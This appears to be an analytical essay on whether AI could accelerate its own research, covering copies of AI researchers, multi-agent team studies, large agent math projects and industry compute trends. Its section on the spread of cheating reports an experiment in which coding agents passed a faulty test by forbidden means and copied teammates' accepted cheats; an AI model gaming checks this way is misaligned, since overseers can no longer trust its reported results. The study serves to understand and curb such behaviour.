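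The few thousand achieve so much only because the rest of humanity educated them, makes their chips and generates their electricity, as Chollet could point out. But AI researchers in the same company would have the same suppliers, so they could speed up the work without replacing civilisation, if they did more with what it provides than the current staff can. Their dependence on it would still limit the gain. Yudkowsky himself guessed that running AI researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed up progress only 50 times, because experiments would not speed up equally. But even if λ is 0.75, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for research in general, 100 times as many researchers would at first make progress 32 times as fast.

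This reply to Chollet is weaker if AI workers are few or slow. With 5,200 units of work, the company has only doubled its research staff, which is valuable but far too little to speed up progress dramatically within months.

Speeding up all of technology would take much more research. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise about 600-fold, to the equivalent of six billion human researchers. The first half-million copies would therefore make little difference outside a few chosen fields. In fields such as drug development, AI would also have to wait for slow physical experiments.

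A fast takeoff has to end with AI far beyond humanity as a whole, and running many expert copies won't achieve that quickly on its own. The smallest of DeepMind's hypothetical expert groups does 100,000 years of work in a decade. Counting only hours of work, 520,000 expert copies would match that in ten weeks, and 5,200 would take 19 years. But nobody can split a ten-year project into half a million ten-week pieces and do them all at once, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

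The AI population would also grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that it could increase 25-fold a year, 10-fold from more efficient models and 2.5-fold from more chips. Starting from 520,000, AI workers would outnumber the world's researchers after 11 months and the world's population after three years. At the fivefold annual growth in their conservative scenario, reaching these points would take 22 months and six years, respectively. Either growth rate would transform the world, but neither would be quick enough for a fast takeoff, which would take days or months, unless AI sped up its own improvement.

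### Numbers in place of quality

Counting workers assumes that enough weak researchers can do the job of a strong one. Tadepalli doubts this, and thinks it implausible that a class of first-year computer science students, however large, could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A larger class can run more experiments, but it gains little if none of its members would think of the right one. Kasparov's victory over thousands of weaker players supports Tadepalli, so the game that Yudkowsky used against Chollet also counts against relying on copies.

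How serious this is depends on how capable the copied AI is. DeepMind's standard for AGI is the median person, who can't do AI research, and half a million such people might contribute almost nothing to it. If the AI is as good a researcher as Radford, the company has the equivalent of half a million Radfords. AI companies have strong reasons to make the first such AI much better than the median person at programming and research. But Chan and colleagues avoid the problem in their estimate of millions of top researchers only by assuming that AI has already reached that level.

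A smaller number of better AI researchers can also do more than a larger number of ordinary ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. Suppose a company can choose between 520,000 ordinary AI researchers and 52,000 that cost ten times as much to run but each do the work of 100 ordinary ones. The smaller group does ten times as much work for the same money. The company would then run fewer copies than it could afford, and counting them would underestimate what its AI can do.

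### The price of a better copy

However, better models may cost more to run without such a large gain in productivity. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI might need much more compute and might be required for a large share of useful work. They think this is most likely in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both benefit from using the strongest model available. The number of copies of the best model could then stay low even as older models become very cheap to run.

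A commenter on *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, a forum discussion of many fast copies of an AI, put this objection more bluntly. The commenter suggested that for decades, computers might run a human-level mind only at a fiftieth of human speed. Half a million copies would then do the work of about 10,000 people, but each would need 50 weeks to finish a week's thinking. More copies would not help with a problem that one mind has to work through step by step.

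That handicap would probably not last for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of a given level of ability has fallen tenfold a year. At that rate, a 50-fold disadvantage would disappear in about 20 months. But companies might prefer to spend those gains on stronger models. The number of copies of the best model would then grow only with the supply of chips, and at 2.5-fold a year it would take more than three years to go from 520,000 to ten million.

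### Perfect copies and shared blind spots

Compared with people, a group of AI workers would have some unusual strengths. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that increase with more compute:

- faster input and output
- faster thinking
- larger and more accurate memory
- the ability to move from one computer to another
- perfect copying, including everything the system has learned
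- direct sharing of experience between copies

AI could avoid some of the limits that shape human societies, such as how much one person can learn. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) models a group whose members can each learn a fixed amount, b. A specialist can put all of it into one field, while someone who studies M fields can learn only b/M in each. Specialists know more about their own fields, but they have less in common and find it harder to work together. An AI with a much larger memory could be expert in many fields, so its copies would spend less time explaining things to one another.

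Perfect copying also changes the model of how skills pass between generations. People lose some of a skill whenever they teach it, so the gap g is large and only a large population can preserve difficult skills. For AI, g is zero, so ten copies could preserve a skill as well as ten million. But if the copies are identical and have had identical experiences, the spread w is zero too. The formula then gives z, the skill they started with, however large the group is, so the copies can't improve without differences between them.

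Shared weaknesses also make researchers worse at checking one another's work. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 99.5%, but if 50 copies always notice the same things, the chance remains 10%. Sharing every experience at once could make this worse. Muthukrishna and Henrich warn that too many connections reduce variety in a group, because everyone adopts whichever solution looks best. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, large groups that were only partly connected made the most complex objects.

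Developers can make copies of a model differ by training them as specialists, giving them separate tasks, or limiting what they share with one another. They can also combine models from several companies. Evans and colleagues report that some reasoning models generate debates between different perspectives, including questions and corrections, although their developers had rewarded them only for accurate answers.

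Copying an AI also avoids the drop in quality that comes with hiring more and more people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that this drop explains about half of the apparent waste from adding researchers. The millionth copy of an AI is as good as the first, but it is equally likely to miss whatever the first one missed, unless its training or task has made it think differently.

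## Experiments and case reports on groups of AI agents

A group of AI agents can outperform a single agent just by doing more work. Five agents that each answer a question once use about five times the compute of one agent, and a single agent also does better if it can try five times. To find out whether working together adds anything, researchers have to give the single agent the same total compute as the group.

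Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found that a group's advantage often depends on what it is compared with. In one study, a model that answered once was right 67.0% of the time, averaged over 14 combinations of models and tests, while five copies that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among the same five copies' first answers, from before the debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so debating lowered the group's accuracy. Across the audit, groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a model answering repeatedly. In 53 of these, the group had no advantage over the model that answered repeatedly.

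### Small teams on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest of these controlled studies. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them
- a centralised team, in which a coordinator hands out the work and checks the results
- a decentralised team, in which agents debate as equals until they agree
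- a hybrid team, with a coordinator and some direct messages between the other agents

They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Single agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% | 28% |
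| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Software engineering | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |

On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but results varied widely. Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third studies its operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. The teams assigned one agent to research a recipe that a single search provides and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and they used up their budget on messages.

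Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table roughly fits this rule. The best team did better than a single agent on all three tasks below that threshold and worse on two of the three above it. The rule also held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software engineering and command-line work. But the exact figure is fragile because it depends on an estimated effect of team size that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that teams help less where a single agent does well also weakens considerably once the analysis accounts for the small number of tasks, which is only six.

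Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple model that would produce such a threshold. Suppose that in each round of discussion, an agent with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 20% chance of abandoning it. The share of right answers then moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. One round of discussion would raise a group that starts at 40% to 50%, but lower a group that starts at 80% to 70%.

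Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched budgets differently, by giving a single agent and a whole team the same limit on reasoning tokens. The questions required several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best of five team designs 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. Because the single agent's lead almost vanished as the budget grew, the result is better evidence that dividing a small budget is wasteful than that teams are worse in general.

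Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Any message that an agent writes comes from information it already has, so a perfect reasoner with access to all of that information could never do worse than a team that passes summaries around. Real models are not perfect reasoners, and when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the question material with random ones, a team that worked through the problem in stages beat the single agent. The argument also assumes that the agents gain no new information as they work, but agents that run programs or look up documents do.

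These studies are a poor guide to very large projects. Kim and colleagues used models from 2025, mostly in teams of three or four, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A task of that size fits easily in a single agent's context window, so the agent has little to gain from the help of other agents.

### Speed, specialisation and the cost of talking

Dividing work among agents saves time but doesn't reduce the total effort, and may increase it. Specialisation has a separate benefit, because agents that know different things can together solve problems that none could solve alone. Genewein and colleagues think that groups of AI agents now benefit mostly from working in parallel. The agents' specialisation is often superficial, since the "specialists" are usually one general model with different instructions.

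Mixing different models has not helped much so far. In Kim and colleagues' web research task, centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, and most of that gain came from the stronger model.

The cost of coordination depends on how many agents there are and who has to talk to whom. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns that a team of n agents took to finish a task:

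T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

A team of ten would need about 157 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and on a fixed budget each turn would have to be very short. In tests with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best in teams of seven, and a stronger one did best in smaller teams. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. This measures only cost, so a larger team might still be worth paying for if it finished sooner or built something better.

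Neither result implies that groups have to stay small. If every agent talks to every other, ten agents need 45 links and 10,000 agents need about 50 million. If they all work from one shared record, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Genewein and colleagues add that AI groups may need fewer layers of management than human ones, because an AI at the centre could communicate directly with every member. They cite 2026 studies of "multi-agent scaling laws" by Ord, by Qi and colleagues, and by Tomašev and colleagues, which examine how adding agents speeds up work but raises its total cost. That trade-off depends on how easily the work divides and how the group is organised.

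### Shared errors and the spread of cheating

Groups can also multiply mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. Those figures measure the extra work that mistakes caused during a run. The effect on results was much smaller, with independent teams failing at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%. Members of the independent teams also had no way to correct one another, since the program that joined their outputs did not take a vote. Still, the lower amplification in centralised teams suggests that checking each member's work is valuable.

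The check itself can be flawed, and agents can learn from one another how to exploit the flaw. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass only by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

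The table shows how often agents cheated. The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with no earlier work to see | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates in view | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in view, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in view, after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |
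| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing no earlier work on the last one | 32% |

The high cheating rate in the first round came from one line in the teams' instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Single agents given the same line cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68.

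The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but this only partly solved the problem, because about a third of the agents that saw the results cheated anyway. Vaid suggests two explanations for the copying. The first is that a label marking a cheat as accepted works as permission, and the second is that the cheat shows other agents a method that passes when every honest attempt fails. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the labels clearly mattered. Most agents still copied the cheat, which is evidence for the second explanation.

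Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after that to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so cheating on one problem did not always lead to cheating on the next.

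Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. In most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, and every task had a fault that made honest success impossible. The results therefore show how quickly a whole group can adopt the same bad solution, but not how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

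### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The largest reported groups have worked on mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents ran on an unreleased model, wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages.

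OpenAI's staff supplied much of the strategy. They gave groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it. They also set easier problems, one of which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down without any outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model during the run.

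GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the cost at "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens in the wider effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million.

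The fairest comparison is with a handful of specialists, some of whom also had AI to help them, rather than with the whole profession's work over the roughly 90 years that mathematicians had failed to settle the question. Few people had tried to make the equations break down by choosing the outside force. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that this might work. About a year before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up the approach with the help of language models. Progress was slow until August 2026, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force.

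Credit for the proof is in dispute. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later connected the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. OpenAI thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was useful because it suggested that such problems could now be solved.

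The number of agents mattered for speed. If all 10,000 worked for the full 88 hours, a single agent writing at the same rate would have needed about a century to produce as many tokens. This speedup doesn't show that the agents achieved more by communicating than they would have separately. OpenAI did not report a run in which 10,000 agents worked on the same problem without exchanging ideas.

### A proof rewritten for a computer

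Another large project set out to formalise a proof people had already found. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, including all the steps a human reader would fill in. This requires a lot of mathematics, but the main ideas are known in advance.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> if n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's statements, and proved about 29,500 of them. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on the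 main Lean library, and adapted 106 files from earlier human projects.

The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps every statement in one shared tree that shows which results depend on which others, so an agent can choose an unproved statement and work on it without knowing the rest of the project. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

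This is the closest either case comes to an experiment on organisation, because the same kind of agents failed with one system and succeeded with another. The successful run also reused some work from the failed attempts, so the comparison isn't clean. But it suggests that a good shared record can matter as much as the number of agents.

Lean accepted the finished proof, and two independent checking programs confirmed it. The extra checks were worthwhile because a checker can have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean, since repaired, that let a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem pass. The flaw doesn't cast doubt on the real proof, but in a group that copies whatever the checker accepts, proofs that exploit such a flaw could spread as Vaid's cheats did.

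The agents' work should be compared with the human effort to formalise the theorem, not with the 350 years that people spent looking for a proof. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise the theorem, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he held a five-year grant for the work. By that measure, the agents did in 11 days what a group of specialists expected to take years. The products differ, though. The agents' 13 million lines of code are more than five times the length of the main Lean library, and are not in a form that the library would accept. Buzzard called the achievement extraordinary, but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

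### What successful cases leave out

Companies tend to announce the projects that work. OpenAI had its agents work on every open Millennium problem and several others, then concentrated on the one that looked most promising. More than half of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's report gives no success rate for groups of this kind. Anthropic did describe its failed attempts, but nobody knows how many similar projects at other companies failed without an announcement.

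The cases also lack controls. Measuring what a group adds would require running the same model on the same problem with one, a hundred and ten thousand agents, at equal total cost, and repeating each run several times. Nobody has published such a test, which would cost millions of dollars per run. Some of the success may come from better models, the choice of problem or people's guidance, and the reports don't separate these causes.

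Mathematics that a computer can check also suits large groups unusually well. Once agents agree on the statement of an intermediate result, one of them can prove it while others build on it, and none of them has to read the proof, so they need to communicate less. The checker also stops errors from spreading. If each of the 29,500 results in the Fermat project had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an undetected mistake, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 5%. With a sound checker, the group can accept a result from any agent, however unreliable, and needs only one successful attempt at each result.

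People had no such tool when they classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Scientific American puts the proof at 10,000 to 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* describes the work as an effort across generations and countries, and examines the role of trust and consensus in it. Much large-scale human work still depends on trust, because no program can determine whether medical researchers asked the right question or a company chose the right product.

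AI research falls somewhere in between. A computer can measure whether a change makes training faster, as in METR's test with the NanoGPT speedrun, so ten thousand agents could divide up the testing of ideas much as they divide up a proof. But they would have no equivalent of Lean for checking which ideas are worth testing.

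## The record of the AI industry

Leading AI companies increase their computing power, staff and research at the same time, so their record can't isolate the effect of any one input. But it does show how fast AI ability has grown as those inputs increased, in the companies where a takeoff would have to begin.

### Compute, money and algorithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives growth rates for the main inputs, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* adds figures for two companies.

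| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

The first three figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Measured in doublings, roughly three-quarters of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending and a quarter from better chips. Epoch AI's 90% range for the growth in training compute is 4- to 6-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

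This pace will be hard to keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. The industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production further would take dramatic economic changes.

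Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. Tadepalli's central estimate was 2.5-fold a year, and Genewein and colleagues cite estimates from 3- to 6-fold. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.9- to 37-fold. Magic's improvement in its own training method works out at about 22-fold a year, though part of that was catching up with competitors.

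Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Estimates based on pretraining loss leave out improvements in reinforcement learning and other later training. Estimates based on test scores include those improvements, but can also count a small model's gains as algorithmic progress when it learned by imitating a large model that someone had to pay for first.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, Whitfill and colleagues' interval implies that effective compute grows between 10-fold and 185-fold a year, so nobody can say precisely how much AI ability has improved with each doubling of effective compute. Physical compute and spending are easier to measure than effective compute.

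### What the inputs bought

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many tests into one scale, on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 has about 130 points and GPT-5 about 150. GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so each extra point has come with about 12% more compute.

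By contrast, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table compares these trends with Epoch AI's growth rates for training compute and cost, assuming those rates held throughout. A figure below 1 means the horizon grew more slowly than the input.

| Period | Growth in time horizon per year | Relative to training compute | Relative to training cost |
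|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 3.6-fold | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Since 2024 | 17-fold | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Over the whole period, time horizon per unit of training compute fell by about a quarter every year, while time horizon per dollar stayed roughly the same. On the two more recent trends, both rose every year. Some of that improvement came from letting models reason for longer, which adds a cost to every use that the training figures don't include.

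The trend also depends on which tasks are used. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and METR thinks the new set gave a different result largely because its mix of difficulty is slightly different. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

Returns to compute have fallen on the ECI but recently risen on time horizons, for many of the same models. The results again differ because the measures use different scales. The ECI rises linearly and the time horizon rises exponentially, and Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing the two. Genewein and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in ability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Time horizons are the better guide to what work AI could take over, because they are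 measured in hours of human work.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. Progress accelerated on three of the measures (the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests). On these three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several curves that keep accelerating fitted some of the measures about as well as a single change of pace did, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating.

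The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

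Tests on which models can still improve substantially are useful for checking recent progress. One is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July 2026 with 30.2% and solved five tasks that every previous model had failed. GPT-6 Astra later scored from 62.7% to 99.9%, depending on the software around it, which suggests that the test will soon be too easy to measure further progress.

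Revenue is another output, and it has no maximum score. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Revenue also depends on how many customers have adopted AI, but these figures give no sign that commercial returns on spending are falling.

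### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues explain how ability can keep growing exponentially while each added unit of compute adds less to it. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so the comparison isolates the effect of training compute. Each doubling of compute raised the time horizon by about 37%.

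At that rate, a fivefold increase in compute roughly doubles the horizon. If algorithms also become 3.5 times as efficient in the same year, the horizon grows by another factor of 1.8, for a total of about 3.7-fold, close to the trend since 2019. This match isn't independent evidence, because Whitfill and colleagues calculated the 3.5 from the time-horizon trend. By these figures, a company that stopped increasing its training compute would immediately lose more than half of the growth.

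Slower growth in compute could also slow algorithmic progress, if better algorithms depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do. Their model uses Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only research input, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute took twice as long to double, the time horizon would too.

They then applied this rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute keeps to its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, it would reach the one-month horizon seven years later than under the simple trend. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

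By a rough estimate from the same rule, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 230 if the growth of leading companies' compute fell from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the current growth rate of chip sales. The horizon would still grow about threefold a year, which is fast by most standards.

Parts of the forecast are weakly supported. Time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, but the line flattened slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real and continues, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the forecasting model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. The forecast dates also assume the older seven-month doubling time, and progress has since been faster.

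Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because research labor, whether human or AI, doesn't limit progress in it. The forecast therefore shows how much a compute slowdown would matter if AI doesn't take over the research, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will do so.

### Rising spending and shrinking test gains

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) cites the industry's record as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He argues that if AI were automating its own improvement, each gain should take less human effort and computing, but companies were spending more for smaller gains.

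The main problem with MMLU is that it has a maximum score. A model that goes from 44% to 60% eliminates 29% of its wrong answers, while one that goes from 88% to 91.6% eliminates 30% but gains only 3.6 points. Progress on the ECI and on time horizons sped up over the last part of the same period.

The spending figures are also a poor measure of research input. They come from firms that track investment in AI, and they rose less than fivefold over the whole period, while the training compute of leading models grew by about that much every year. Using compute instead would make the returns on MMLU look far worse than El Louadi suggests, but the benchmark's ceiling would still be a problem.

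El Louadi also presents a chart in which progress since 2012 follows a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth of training compute, using Kaplan's scaling law to convert compute into loss, instead of plotting test results. It would therefore have been smooth however much AI had contributed to the research.

His conclusion that progress up to 2025 depended on ever larger resources under human control is well supported, but it is weaker evidence about the future. In most models of an intelligence explosion, spending also rises until AI does a large share of the research. Companies may also spend more because returns are good. A company will spend another billion dollars if it expects the resulting improvement to be profitable, even if the last billion bought a larger improvement.

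### What the companies report

Companies have given different answers on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

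According to the same report, AI wrote over 75% of production code, and the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

A month later, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements can be reconciled, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can happen without progress accelerating. AI's help may even be keeping progress steady as improvements get harder to find. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress,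 since each may be a small improvement.

Anthropic reports larger effects. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which summarises Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, and code output per person rose eightfold. More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, since people may use code for less important work when it is easier to produce. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

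METR later assessed Anthropic and found that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. This is the strongest evidence of acceleration at any company. It doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's report, because the measures differed and the two companies may have made different progress with automation.

A large gain in one part of the work can become a small gain overall. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster. This shortened the whole training run by 1%, and halving the training time would take about 70 such gains. In a more recent and larger example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses a larger one's next words, and the result made text generation more than 15%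 more efficient.

Controlled trials could provide better evidence than company statements, but they have become harder to run. In a trial from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. It began a larger trial with newer tools that August. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from the tools, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up.

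### The pace of public discoveries

If AI were greatly speeding up research, public records might show it. In an August 2026 note on discoveries, METR looked for changes of pace in dozens of these records and found a different answer in each of three fields.

The discovery of software vulnerabilities has accelerated sharply. The makers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. However, in one database, the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number newly reported rose by 45%. Many of the new discoveries may matter less than earlier ones, though attacks can also come months or years after a disclosure.

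Mathematics has probably accelerated too, but METR found this harder to measure. Monthly papers in combinatorics on a leading preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the number of papers is weak evidence of their value. AI also helped solve three problems from established lists of important open questions. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came after METR's note, strengthens the case that mathematics has accelerated.

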